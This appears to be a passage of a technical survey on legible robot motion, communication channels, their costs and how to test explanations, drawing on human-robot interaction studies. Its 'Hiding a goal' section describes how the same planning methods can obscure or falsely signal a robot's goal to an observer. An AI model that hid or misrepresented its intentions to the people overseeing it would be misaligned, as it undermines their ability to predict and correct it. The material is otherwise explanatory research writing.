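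Some goals can't be made clear by bending the path. Suppose a third shelf, C, stands between the other two at (0, 4). Bending left suggests A and bending right suggests B, so the most legible path to C is also the most predictable one. When the robot is halfway up the middle, the colleague gives C a probability of about 0.36, barely more than the one in three they started with. The robot could name shelf C on a screen instead.

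Obstacles make the conflict worse. People expect a robot to keep well clear of obstacles, so the cost function has to include closeness to them as well as effort. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes closer to an obstacle than people would expect because this takes the robot away from the wrong goal. A designer can prevent this by setting a fixed safety distance.

### Whether people recognise the goal sooner

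In an online experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, 432 people watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person. In each video, the dot or hand moved towards one of two objects close together. One group stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. They got no points for a wrong answer, and more points the earlier they gave a correct one. Legible movements scored 6.75 on average and predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for guessing at random times. The difference was significant, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

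Another group knew the goal in advance, drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher overall. The difference was clear for the dot but absent for HERB. The paper also reports a difference for the person, but the printed p-value of 0.28 isn't significant and may be a misprint.

Recognising a goal in a video is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that people work better with a robot that moves this way. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups and the participant collected the matching ingredients from coloured bins. The critical order was the third, when two cups remained, close together and further from the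 robot. Everyone worked with three types of movement, in an order that varied between participants:

- **Functional motion** reached the cup without hitting anything, but the arm might twist and turn on the way. The planner worked partly at random, and the researchers used the least legible of several paths it produced.
- **Predictable motion** reached directly for the cup.
- **Legible motion** swung away from the wrong cup.

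The researchers gave all the movements the same duration and measured how long participants took to identify the cup, either by saying its colour or by reaching for an ingredient. Legible motion reduced this time by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. Participants were by far the slowest with functional motion. On the first order, when the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

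Despite the gain in recognition, total task time was only slightly lower with legible than with predictable motion, and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.27). Recordings showed that some people identified the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which lost part of the time they had saved. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible robot, but its ratings for fluency, trust and safety weren't significantly higher than the predictable robot's. The researchers deliberately picked unclear paths for functional motion, so its poor results show the effect of an unlucky path rather than how such planners perform on average.

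Participants also tended to say that they would have expected the legible motion, and some described the direct reach as inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, mistaking the movement that had been easiest to work with for the one they had expected. In an online follow-up, 16 people saw a movement from the practice round, pictured the reach they expected on the critical order, and only then watched videos of the legible and direct reaches. They didn't have to guess the goal, and they chose the direct reach as the better match about 70% of the time. Researchers who want to find out what people expect from a robot therefore need to ask before the task.

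### From paths to sequences of actions

A robot can also reveal its goal by choosing which actions to take and in what sequence. If it has to pack either a fragile order or a heavy one, fetching the padding first shows that the order is fragile, while fetching the tape first doesn't show which order it is packing. Changing the sequence may take no extra effort.

MacNally and colleagues called this transparent planning in 2018. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes it as planning in which the agent models how each action would change an observer's beliefs and uses its actions to communicate its goal when it has no other means. Chakraborti and colleagues consider transparent planning equivalent to legible planning. They add that a single action can be enough, because once the goal is clear, the agent can complete the task in any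 way.

These methods assume that every action works. In 2020, Miura and Zilberstein extended legibility to actions with uncertain outcomes by planning over the state of the world and the observer's beliefs together. Suppose the warehouse robot can open the gate to B's aisle by remote control, which would raise the colleague's belief in B from 0.5 to 0.9. The gate sticks half the time, and then the colleague sees nothing, so trying to open it raises the belief to 0.7 on average. If turning towards the aisle reliably raises it to 0.75 and is just as efficient, the robot should turn. According to Persiani and Hellström, Miura and Zilberstein also found that an agent can keep making its plan more legible by making it less efficient, so a designer nearly always has to balance the two. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that Miura's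 later work adds explicit messages to the same kind of model.

Persiani and Hellström's own method doesn't need a specialised planner. It works with any problem written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and has four steps:

1. An existing planner produces many different plans, up to 200 in the tests, that achieve the agent's real goal.
2. The software translates each plan into the observer's model, which may lack some of the actions or details.
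3. After each action, it calculates a ratio R for every possible goal. R is the cost of the cheapest plan for that goal, divided by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes everything the observer has seen. The observer's belief in the goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), where a smaller τ means that the observer draws sharper distinctions.
4. It averages the plan's legibility over all its steps, subtracts a penalty γ for each action, and picks the plan with the highest result.

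For example, suppose a fragile order and a heavy one each take at least four actions. The robot fetches padding, which is part of the shortest plan for the fragile order but would lengthen the plan for the heavy one to six actions. R is 1 for the fragile order and 4/6 for the heavy one. If τ is 0.2 and the observer initially thought both orders equally likely, they now give the fragile order a probability of 0.84.

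The translation in step 2 matters when the observer and the agent have different information about the world. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue robot whose commander watches its position on a map without obstacles. The robot judges a route's legibility on the commander's map but its difficulty of travel on its own map, so it may cross rough ground to make its goal clear to the commander.

In tests on nine standard sets of problems, the method found more legible plans, but they were often much longer. Without a length penalty, the chosen plans scored on average 1.54 times as high for legibility as the shortest plans and were 2.09 times as long. With a penalty of γ = 0.01, these ratios fell to 1.16 and 1.36, and with γ = 0.1 the method mostly returned the shortest plan. Results varied widely between problems. In a block-stacking problem where the observer saw everything, plans without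 a penalty grew to more than six times the shortest length because the agent could raise its score by going round in loops. In a problem about detecting intruders, the method improved legibility only when the observer missed some of the actions. The observer was a computer program in every test, so the results don't show whether people would find these plans clearer.

### Legible behaviour in teams

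A detour that slows one agent down can still save the team time. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two agents on a grid have to meet at an exit that only the leader knows. If the leader takes the shortest route, its first five steps could lead to either of two exits, so the follower trails behind it and the pair needs 18 moves. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can cut across, and the pair needs 16.

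In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested the idea in simulation with a leader and a follower. The leader knew the order in which the pair had to complete its goals, and the follower had to infer each goal from the leader's actions. One type of leader tried to finish efficiently. The other received a reward for each action equal to the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing that action in that situation. This reward didn't depend on past actions, so it was easier to calculate than one based on a whole path.

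In one task, the two agents had to collect six food items that neither could lift alone. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each type of leader on grids of seven sizes. Teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the grid sizes and about the same number on the other two. The follower also identified the next item sooner with a legible leader, by half a step to one step on grids up to 8 by 8 squares and by about 8 to 17 steps on larger grids, perhaps because the leader had more room to choose a distinctive route there.

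The benefit was less consistent when the goals could run away. In the other task, the leader and follower hunted seven prey, which moved as far from the hunters as they could. On a 10 by 10 grid, teams with a legible leader caught them all in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for teams with an efficient leader. On the two larger grids, the teams did not differ significantly. Faria and colleagues suggest that the legible leader's indirect routes gave the prey time to group together. They propose a leader that signals while the prey are scattered and moves efficiently once they start to cluster.

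The followers in these experiments all used Bayesian inference and never looked away. A person might miss the signal or hesitate to act on it, as some participants in the tea experiment did.

### When exaggeration misleads

Legible movement works only if the observer interprets it as the model assumes. The two-shelf example shows what can happen otherwise.

**The colleague has another goal in mind.** They may know of a charging point at (3, 4) that the robot's designer left out of the model. If the three goals are equally likely, the straight path gives B a probability of 0.41 at (0.5, 2), the highest of the three. On the path through (1.5, 2), B falls to 0.35 and the charging point rises to 0.54, so the bend meant to rule out A makes the colleague expect the robot to drive past B.

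Prior beliefs can have a similar effect even if the list of goals is right. If the robot usually goes to A and the colleague gives A a prior probability of 0.8, they still think A is more likely when the robot is at (1.5, 2), where the probability of B is 0.44.

The exaggerated path's early signal does little for a colleague who looks up late. The path moves right and then returns to the left, so someone who starts watching when the robot is at (1.5, 2) sees only the return, which also brings the robot closer to A. If they ignore the robot's position and judge only its movement over the next metre up the aisle, their belief in B reaches 0.57, compared with 0.63 for someone who looks up at the same height on the straight path. People do notice position as well as movement, which would help in both cases.

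The observer's viewpoint can also hide the signal. A bend to the right is obvious from the end of the aisle but hard to see from the side. Liu and colleagues cite research by Nikolaidis and colleagues that adapts a robot's movement to where the observer is standing. One path may not suit several people watching from different positions.

**The colleague expects a different kind of movement.** In the video experiment, people didn't rate HERB's direct reach as more predictable. To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five others to explain how they expected the robot to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object unless it came from the side, another that it could move only one joint at a time, and a third that it would grasp the bottle from above. If people already expect a robot to swing wide, they learn little about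 its goal when it does.

A bend can also look like a signal when it isn't one. If the robot is going to A but has to steer through (1.5, 2) to avoid a pallet the colleague can't see, the colleague will give B the same 0.76 as if the robot were signalling. The more consistently a robot signals with bends, the more likely people are to be misled by a bend that has another cause. The robot should therefore check what its path suggests even when it isn't trying to signal, and correct any false impression through another channel, such as by showing "going to A" on its screen.

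### Hiding a goal

The same calculation can find paths that hide the goal from an observer. The program keeps the probability of the true goal low instead of maximising it, or makes several goals look equally likely. Chakraborti and colleagues call this goal obfuscation and describe it as the inverse of legibility. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also extends the mathematics of legibility to deception.

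The warehouse robot could hide its goal by driving straight up the middle to (0, 3) and then turning towards B. For the first three metres, the colleague has no reason to favour either shelf, and the path is just 7% longer than the straight one. To actively deceive the colleague, the robot could go through (−0.5, 2), where A looks more likely, with a probability of 0.61. That path is 11% longer than the straight one, the same length as the path that made B clear.

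An agent might have good reason to hide its goal, for example to escape a pursuer. But a path that looks ambiguous may still reveal the goal to an observer with a copy of the planner, who could run it for each possible goal and see which goal produces the observed path. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore distinguish private plans, which leave several goals possible, from secure plans, which look the same to the observer whichever of those goals the agent has. Persiani and Hellström also cite work by Kulkarni and colleagues on plans that inform allies and mislead opponents at the same time.

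Movement can deceive unintentionally. In the tea experiment, functional motion sometimes seemed to head for the wrong cup, and one participant said that the robot "tricked me", although its planner had no model of an observer. Engineers can catch such paths by calculating which goal an observer would think most likely at each point in a planned movement, and rejecting the movement if a wrong goal stays most likely for more than a moment.

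## Choosing a channel and counting its cost

The warehouse robot can show that it is going to shelf B by bending its path, lighting a lamp, projecting a line on the floor or saying "shelf B" aloud. It can also drive straight there and let the colleague guess. An engineer choosing between these options has to compare the cost of each signal with the mistakes it prevents.

### What a side channel costs

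A side channel does nothing for the task, so everything it uses goes toward communicating. The most visible cost is equipment. Someone has to buy the lamp, projector or headset, keep it clean and repair it. A warehouse with 20 robots and 60 staff needs 20 lamps, or 60 headsets for everyone to see the signals. The cost per message can still be tiny. If a lamp costs 300 euros over its lifetime and signals 100,000 times, each signal costs 0.3 cents (all figures for the warehouse in this section are invented).

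Messages also take time to send and read. In Rosen and colleagues' experiment, people needed 12 seconds with a headset and 19 with a monitor to judge one planned arm movement. That is fast enough for approving a movement in advance, but too slow for a colleague who has four seconds to steer a trolley.

Reading a message takes attention away from the task. In *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, Luebbers (2024) points out that a headset saves people from switching to a separate screen. But they still have to interpret what they see, and extra detail can slow their decisions, as it did in Helldin's target-classification experiment.

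Every new employee and visitor has to learn what a signal means. Untrained viewers misjudged what CoBot was doing 24% of the time even when they saw its lights.

A signal is useless if nobody notices it. *Mirror Skin* (2025) notes that noise limits speech, while lighting and objects in the way limit projections. A lamp that stays lit at least gives people more time to notice it.

Some channels reach more people than necessary. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* describes a scheme from research on automated vehicles that sorts signals by audience: one person, several specific people or anyone nearby. Lamps and loudspeakers reach anyone nearby. If a warehouse robot announces that it is collecting painkillers from shelf B, visitors learn where they are. The robot could instead announce only the shelf and send the details to a staff device.

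Finally, the message has to stay consistent with what the robot does. If the robot's order changes after it has announced B, it can correct the message, which takes more time and attention, or carry on to B, which may now be the worse choice.

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) presents a planner called CommPlan that weighs the cost of each message against its benefit. Unhelkar and colleagues set the costs by judgement and describe modelling them as an under-explored problem. An engineer can get better figures by recording how long staff take to read a signal during a trial and how often they misread or miss it.

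### What movement costs instead

Movement needs no extra equipment and no code for people to learn, but the robot travels farther each time it takes a clearer path. The bend towards B adds 11% to the trip, and in Persiani and Hellström's tests, the most legible plans were on average about twice as long as the shortest ones.

Movement also conveys little detail. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (2023) concludes that movement, gaze and facial expressions can add information without interfering with an interaction, but don't provide in-depth explanations. A bend in the robot's path can show which of two shelves it has chosen, but not that its battery is low. A lamp can signal a low battery without lengthening the trip, as long as people know what the light means.

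### When a signal is worth sending

A signal is worth sending if

(fall in the chance of a wrong guess) × (loss from a wrong guess) > cost of the signal.

Both sides of the comparison need the same unit, such as metres of robot travel. Suppose a wrong guess makes the colleague spend six seconds backing up the trolley, and the company values each second of the colleague's time as much as two seconds of the robot's. The robot travels one metre a second, so the loss is equivalent to 12 metres of travel.

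Halfway along the straight path, the colleague gives B a probability of 0.61. If that is also their chance of guessing right, their chance of guessing wrong is 0.39. The curved path lowers this to 0.24 but adds 0.44 metres, so it is the better choice if a wrong guess is worse than about 2.9 metres of extra travel, which is 0.44 / (0.39 − 0.24).

Now suppose that each use of a lamp costs the equivalent of 0.5 metres, including a share of the equipment and the attention the lamp takes. Suppose also that trained staff misread it 10% of the time and visitors 35%. The calculation assumes that people act on the lamp alone instead of guessing from the robot's movement.

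| Signal | Cost (metres) | Chance of a wrong guess | Pays if a wrong guess costs more than | Total cost if a wrong guess costs 10 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight path) | 0 | 0.39 | – | 3.9 |
| Curved path | 0.44 | 0.24 | About 2.9 metres | 2.8 |
| Lamp, trained staff | 0.5 | 0.10 | About 1.7 metres | 1.5 |
| Lamp, visitors | 0.5 | 0.35 | About 12 metres | 4.0 |

The last column adds the cost of the signal to the expected loss from wrong guesses, so signals can be compared with each other and with silence. Trained staff do better with the lamp than with the curve whenever either is worth using. Visitors always do better with the curve, because it costs less and misleads them less often.

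In a mixed group, the lamp has the lower average cost at a loss of 10 metres if no more than about half the people are visitors. But the average doesn't show that visitors would still guess wrong 35% of the time. If a wrong guess could injure someone, the engineer should choose the signal that works for visitors.

The result also depends on whether people see the lamp. If trained staff miss it 20% of the time and then guess from the straight path, their chance of a wrong guess rises from 0.10 to about 0.16. The lamp is then worth using only if the penalty for a wrong guess is more than about two metres. If visitors ignore the lamp because they don't trust their reading of it, they guess wrong as often as they would without it, and the added 0.5 metres has no benefit.

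### Trading a longer explanation for a costlier plan

An engineer can make the choice by hand for two shelves and a lamp, but a robot with many possible plans and messages needs software to make it. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) developed a method for one version of the problem, in which the agent can either follow its best plan and explain it or follow a worse plan that needs less explanation.

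In the notation used earlier for model reconciliation, the planner chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E to minimise

|E| + α × (C(π, R) − best(R)),

where |E| is the number of corrections and the bracket is the extra cost of departing from the agent's best plan. The plan must work in the agent's model and look best to the person after the corrections. The designer sets α, which determines how many corrections the agent would give to avoid one extra unit of cost.

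Suppose the colleague knows of three aisles that are 8, 10 and 14 metres long. They don't know that aisle 1 is closed, or that aisle 2 is so slippery that crossing it takes the robot as long as 19 metres of normal driving. The robot has two options:

- It takes aisle 3 and explains both facts. The total is 2.
- It takes aisle 2 and explains only that aisle 1 is closed. The colleague then expects aisle 2, but the robot's trip costs five more than necessary. The total is 1 + 5α.

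With α = 0.1, the second option scores 1.5, and the robot crosses the slippery aisle so that its explanation can be one sentence shorter. With α = 1, that option scores 6, so the robot takes aisle 3 and gives the longer explanation. Even with α = 0, the robot has to mention aisle 1, because it can't follow the route the colleague expects.

The software searches through corrected versions of the person's model, as in model reconciliation, but looks for a plan and an explanation at the same time. It stops when it reaches a version in which the best plan is also best for the agent. The search doesn't depend on α, so the designer can change α afterwards and reuse the results. It can be slow. On six test problems, it took between 1 and 45 seconds when the models differed in two ways, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

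The study in which 27 people judged a rescue robot's routes shows how much an agent can gain or lose this way. On average, the routes compared as follows:

| Route | Corrections needed | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the person's map | 0 | 16 |

The balanced route avoids 1.5 corrections and adds three units of cost, or two units per correction avoided. Avoiding the last correction adds another 7.5 units, which is worthwhile only if explaining one fact is very difficult, for example because a robot in a collapsed building has a poor radio link. These ratios are rough because the averages come from different numbers of cases.

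People asked for an explanation about as often with the balanced route as with the robot's best one, because both looked wrong on their own map. So balancing shortened the explanation but didn't make people less likely to need one. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more readily than the other. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α for each person.

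The formula weights every correction equally and leaves out the listener's effort. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding the difficulty of understanding the plan and its explanation. In the warehouse, "aisle 1 is closed" is easier to understand than "my wheels slip on wet concrete when I carry more than 40 kilograms", but the planner would count each as one correction.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* gives a more general version, in which the designer sets separate weights for the cost of the plan, the cost of the messages and how strange the plan still looks.

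The book adapts this approach to legibility, where a message that names the goal competes with the extra effort of showing it through movement. The planner minimises

plan cost + message cost + γ × chance of a wrong guess.

The last term has to use the probability of a wrong guess. The book prints it with the probability of a right one, which would make a planner that minimises the total favour unclear plans. If γ is the loss from a wrong guess, measured in metres, the formula is the rule from the two-shelf example applied to every path and message the robot could choose.

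If the colleague already knows the goal but not the route, the robot can promise part of its plan instead, such as "I will unload at A before I go to B". This narrows down what the robot might do while leaving it free to choose its path.

### Pricing messages as the task unfolds

CommPlan also decides when to speak. Unhelkar and colleagues tested it in a kitchen where a person made four sandwiches while a robot arm poured four cups of juice. The two couldn't use the same station at once. The robot could announce its next action, ask the person where they were going, or ask them to make the next sandwich at a particular station.

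The planner charges more for a message that comes soon after another. With the settings used in the experiment, a message sent t seconds after the last one costs

15^(1 − t/3) for t up to 3, and 1 after that.

The penalty for a second message would be 15 if it were sent immediately, about 4 after a second and a half, and 1 after three seconds. The planner also scores whether messages match behaviour, losing points if the robot announces an action and doesn't carry it out, and gaining points if it does.

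Every 0.3 seconds, the robot estimates where the person is heading and compares possible movements and messages by their expected effect on the task. It learned how people move between stations from 12 recorded sessions in which nobody spoke. The researchers set the assumed effects of messages by hand, including a 90% chance that the person would answer a question.

Fifteen people worked with the robot under three conditions. In one it was silent. In another it followed fixed rules, such as announcing every new activity and asking a question when every destination had a probability below 0.35. In the third it used CommPlan.

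| Condition | Team score | Time (seconds) | Robot messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −312 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

The score penalised time and collisions but not messages. CommPlan scored significantly higher than both alternatives. The differences in completion time (p = 0.11) and in participants' opinions of the robot weren't significant.

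The robot with fixed rules did slightly worse than the silent one, although the paper reports no test of that difference. In MIT CSAIL's *Teaching robots workplace etiquette*, Li compares such rules to a co-worker who won't stop sending Slack messages. But CommPlan sent one more message on average than the fixed-rule robot, so sending fewer messages can't explain its advantage. It may have chosen better moments and content. It also planned movements and messages together, while the fixed-rule robot chose its movements as if it couldn't speak. To measure how much each difference contributed, an experiment would need to include a version that plans messages well but separately from movements.

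CommPlan sometimes repeated itself, for example by announcing the same cup twice. A developer can discourage this by lengthening the period in which messages carry a higher penalty. Unhelkar and colleagues found it harder to set sensible penalties as the number of possible messages grew, and they used the same penalties for every participant. *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (2020) also has the agent plan its messages in advance, using an approximation of what the person believes.

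### Combining channels

Using two channels makes it less likely that someone misses a message, provided the channels fail for different reasons. Suppose the colleague misses the lamp 20% of the time and a spoken "shelf B" 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, the colleague misses both 4% of the time. A lamp and a curved path are a weaker combination, because a colleague with their back turned misses both.

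Two channels can also give conflicting readings. Suppose trained staff read the lamp correctly 90% of the time and the curve 76% of the time, again independently. Both readings indicate the right shelf in 68% of cases and the wrong one in 2.4%, and they disagree in 29%. A colleague who waits whenever they disagree will rarely steer to the wrong shelf, but will often lose time. If each wait counts as a loss of one metre, adding the curve to the lamp is worthwhile only when a wrong guess counts as a loss of more than about 10 metres.

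Sometimes the robot's signals do conflict, rather than a person misreading them. If the lamp shows B while the robot swerves towards A to avoid a pallet, the colleague can't tell whether the lamp is out of date or the swerve is a detour. The software should therefore generate all the signals from the same plan and check them against the path. If a conflict is unavoidable, the robot can slow down until its movement matches the lamp again.

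Researchers have mostly studied channels one at a time. Of the 71 papers covered in *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction*, 49 used something visual, 20 used speech and six used touch, but only 14 combined modalities, 13 of them pairing sight with sound. Only 24 papers measured whether people understood the robot, so a channel's popularity is weak evidence of how well it works. In one of those 24, Kim and Hinds found that people understood the robot less when it explained itself.

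*Designing Intent* (2025) recommends redundant signals where the stakes are high and subtle touch signals where people mustn't be distracted. It also calls for systematic comparisons of signal combinations, since the best one may depend on the task and the person's role.

Such a comparison has to include conflicting signals as well as matching ones. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 people each watched ten of 78 videos of a four-legged robot crossing, turning, passing or starting to move. The robot gave no signal, one signal, several matching signals or conflicting ones, using movement, lights, text and sound. Participants predicted its next action and rated their confidence. Confidence matters because someone who notices a conflict can wait, while someone who is confidently wrong may step into the robot's path.

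Videos also leave out much of what makes people miss a signal at work. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) therefore compares two sets of signals online and in person: light strips on a mobile robot's base, and the speech, gestures and head movements of a small humanoid. The study also looks at speech alone, because comparing the lights with all three humanoid cues together can't show which cue makes a difference.

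### Matching channels to situations

A channel that suits one person may not suit another, so an engineer should start with who needs the message and what they will do with it. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* lists general strengths and limits of each sense. Visual signals can show exact positions but get lost in clutter. Sound can reach people in a cluttered space, but it can also irritate them or be drowned out by noise. Touch can prompt one person at a time but usually expresses less. Together with the costs above, these strengths and limits suggest the following starting points, which the engineer should test on site.

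| Situation | Channel to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor needs to know which of a few places the robot is heading for | A slightly exaggerated path | Adds distance to every trip and carries little detail |
| Trained staff need the same few messages all day | Lamps | Visitors may misread them |
| People on foot need to keep out of the robot's way | A path projected on the floor | Bright light or objects can hide it |
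| One person works close to a drone or robot arm | A headset | Nobody else sees the path |
| Someone looking elsewhere needs an urgent warning | A short sound, or a vibrating wearable in a noisy place | Sound disturbs others, and a wearable works only if the person has it on |
| Someone asks why the robot changed its route | Speech or text | Takes time to hear or read |
| A supervisor needs to approve or edit a plan | An interactive screen | Takes attention from other work |
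| A wrong guess could injure someone | Two channels that fail for different reasons, and a slower robot | Signals may conflict, and the task takes longer |
| The message wouldn't change what anyone does | None, but keep the reason in the log | Someone has to ask for it later |

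## Testing whether an explanation is true, understood and useful

A good explanation reports what actually produced the agent's behaviour, helps people predict what the agent will do, and leads to better results than working without it. Engineers should test these properties in that order, because an explanation can pass one test and fail the next, and making a false explanation clearer only makes people more confident in a wrong prediction. Suppose the warehouse robot tells a supervisor that it took aisle 3 because "constraint 14 is active" (the warehouse figures and messages in this section are invented). That may be true, but the supervisor can't predict anything from it. "Aisle 1 is closed" is easier to understand, but it has no practical use if the supervisor has no decision to make about the route.

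### Truth: changing the supposed reason

Suppose the robot reports, "I took aisle 3 because aisle 1 was closed." The execution log can confirm both events, but not the connection between them. To find out whether the closure caused the choice, an engineer can change it in simulation:

1. Run the trip 50 times with aisle 1 closed.
2. Open aisle 1, keep everything else the same, and run the trip 50 times more.
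3. Close aisle 1 again, change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the charger's location, and repeat.

If the robot takes aisle 3 in all 50 runs of the first set, 4 of the second and 49 of the third, the closure caused it to choose that aisle. If it still takes aisle 3 in 47 runs of the second set, the explanation is false or incomplete.

This test can wrongly reject a true reason when either of two reasons would be enough on its own. If the robot is also carrying a crate too wide for aisle 1, it will still avoid the aisle when the aisle is open, even though the closure alone would have kept it out. The engineer should therefore also test each reason with the other one absent. Such tests are especially important for language-model agents, because their stated reasons often omit what influenced them.

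The number of explanations tested matters too. An engineer who checks 100 randomly chosen explanations and finds none false can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the agent's explanations are false. An error rate of up to 3% may be acceptable when the agent explains a routine detour, but not when it tells people an aisle is safe to enter.

### Understanding: predicting the next action

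People often think they understand an agent when they don't, so a test of understanding should ask them to predict what the agent will do next in new situations, including some where copying its last action isn't enough. If the explanation is meant to teach something lasting, people should make their predictions without it in front of them.

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) ran such a test in *A tale of two explanations*, using a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. They split 150 people into five equal groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed, then rated their trust in its ability to open a bottle from 0 to 100. One group saw only the videos. Another also read a short text after each video summarising why the robot had succeeded or failed. The other three also saw live displays of the robot's planned steps, the forces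 on its gripper, or both.

Participants then watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64% |

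Both displays with planned steps significantly increased trust and accuracy compared with no explanation. The text summary significantly improved accuracy but left trust about the same, so a designer who looked only at trust ratings would have dismissed it. The evidence is stronger for accuracy than for trust, because only the two accuracy gains from showing planned steps would remain significant after a strict correction for comparing four explanations with none.

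Accurate prediction is better evidence of understanding than of trust, though Edmonds and colleagues treat it as a second measure of trust. Someone who correctly predicts that a robot will squeeze the wrong part of a cap has good reason not to trust it. The new attempt also used the same bottle as the earlier videos, so the study doesn't show whether people could predict what the robot would do with an unfamiliar bottle.

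### Use: comparing decisions with and without the explanation

To test usefulness, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task without the explanation. They can compare the team's results, how many agent errors people catch, how long they take and their workload. If people decide whether to follow an agent's advice, researchers should count how often they follow it separately for right and wrong advice.

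Suppose an agent gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. A good decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Three groups of people see the same advice with no explanation, explanation X or explanation Y:

| Explanation | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15 | 85 | 75 |
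| X | 74 | 20 | 94 | 74 |
| Y | 74 | 8 | 82 | 86 |

Without an explanation, people follow 70 right recommendations and reject five wrong ones, which gives 75 good decisions. With X, they follow four more right recommendations but also all the wrong ones, so they rely on the agent more and make 74 good decisions. With Y, they rely on the agent less than they do without an explanation, but they make 86 good decisions.

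Someone who followed every recommendation would make 80 good decisions, and only the group with Y does better. That group's trust is also the best calibrated, since its members follow 93% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With X, people follow the agent more often when it is wrong (100%) than when it is right (93%).

Counting good decisions can hide large differences in the time lost to bad ones. If following wrong advice wastes ten minutes and rejecting right advice wastes one, the group without an explanation loses 160 minutes, the group with X loses 206 and the group with Y loses 86. Reading Y for ten seconds each time would add about 17 minutes in total, so Y would still be worthwhile.

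The example assumes that rejecting wrong advice leads to a good decision, which is true when there are only two options. With three aisles, someone could reject the recommended aisle and still pick a wrong one, so the researchers should also record the final choice.

### A robot whose explanations helped people catch its mistakes

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested explanations with a simulated robot that scouted buildings for danger. Before entering each building, participants decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took time to put on and remove, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start. Each mission covered eight buildings, and each participant completed three missions online.

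One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Each version gave its verdict alone, with a confidence level such as 78%, or with what its sensors had detected. Each participant worked with one of the six combinations, and the analysis covered 140 people.

For the robot with the faulty camera, the results were:

| Explanation | Trust (1 to 7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
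|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

Both explanations significantly increased trust, correct decisions and mission success. The rise in how often people followed the robot wasn't significant.

The paper doesn't separately report how often people followed right and wrong recommendations, but it gives the robot's error rate as 16.7%. If that rate applied in every group, people without an explanation followed about 78% of the right recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones, while people shown the confidence level followed about 96% of the right ones and 28% of the wrong ones. People shown the confidence level relied on the robot more overall, as with X, but were better at spotting its mistakes, as with Y.

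The confidence level helped because it tended to fall when the robot was wrong. The camera missed gunmen that other sensors could pick up, and the conflicting readings lowered the robot's confidence. People could learn to put on the gear whenever its confidence was low. A confidence level wouldn't help in this way if the agent were just as confident when it was wrong.

The confidence level also didn't help people understand the fault, since nothing in the message pointed to the camera. Yet participants who saw only the confidence level rated their understanding of the robot's decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those without an explanation. Wang and colleagues call this concerning, because these participants wouldn't know what to repair. The study didn't test their actual understanding.

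### Explanations that made people accept wrong answers

Explanations from language models can lead to over-reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* defines as relying on the models more than their capabilities warrant, for example by accepting wrong outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. The 2025 paper argues that the models' conversational style, complex answers and wide range of uses make over-reliance harder to measure. If a long answer contains nine correct statements and one serious error, recording only whether someone accepted the answer won't show whether they noticed the error.

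In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with help from a language model. They relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether or not the answers were correct. Providing sources increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies than when the explanation was consistent or absent.

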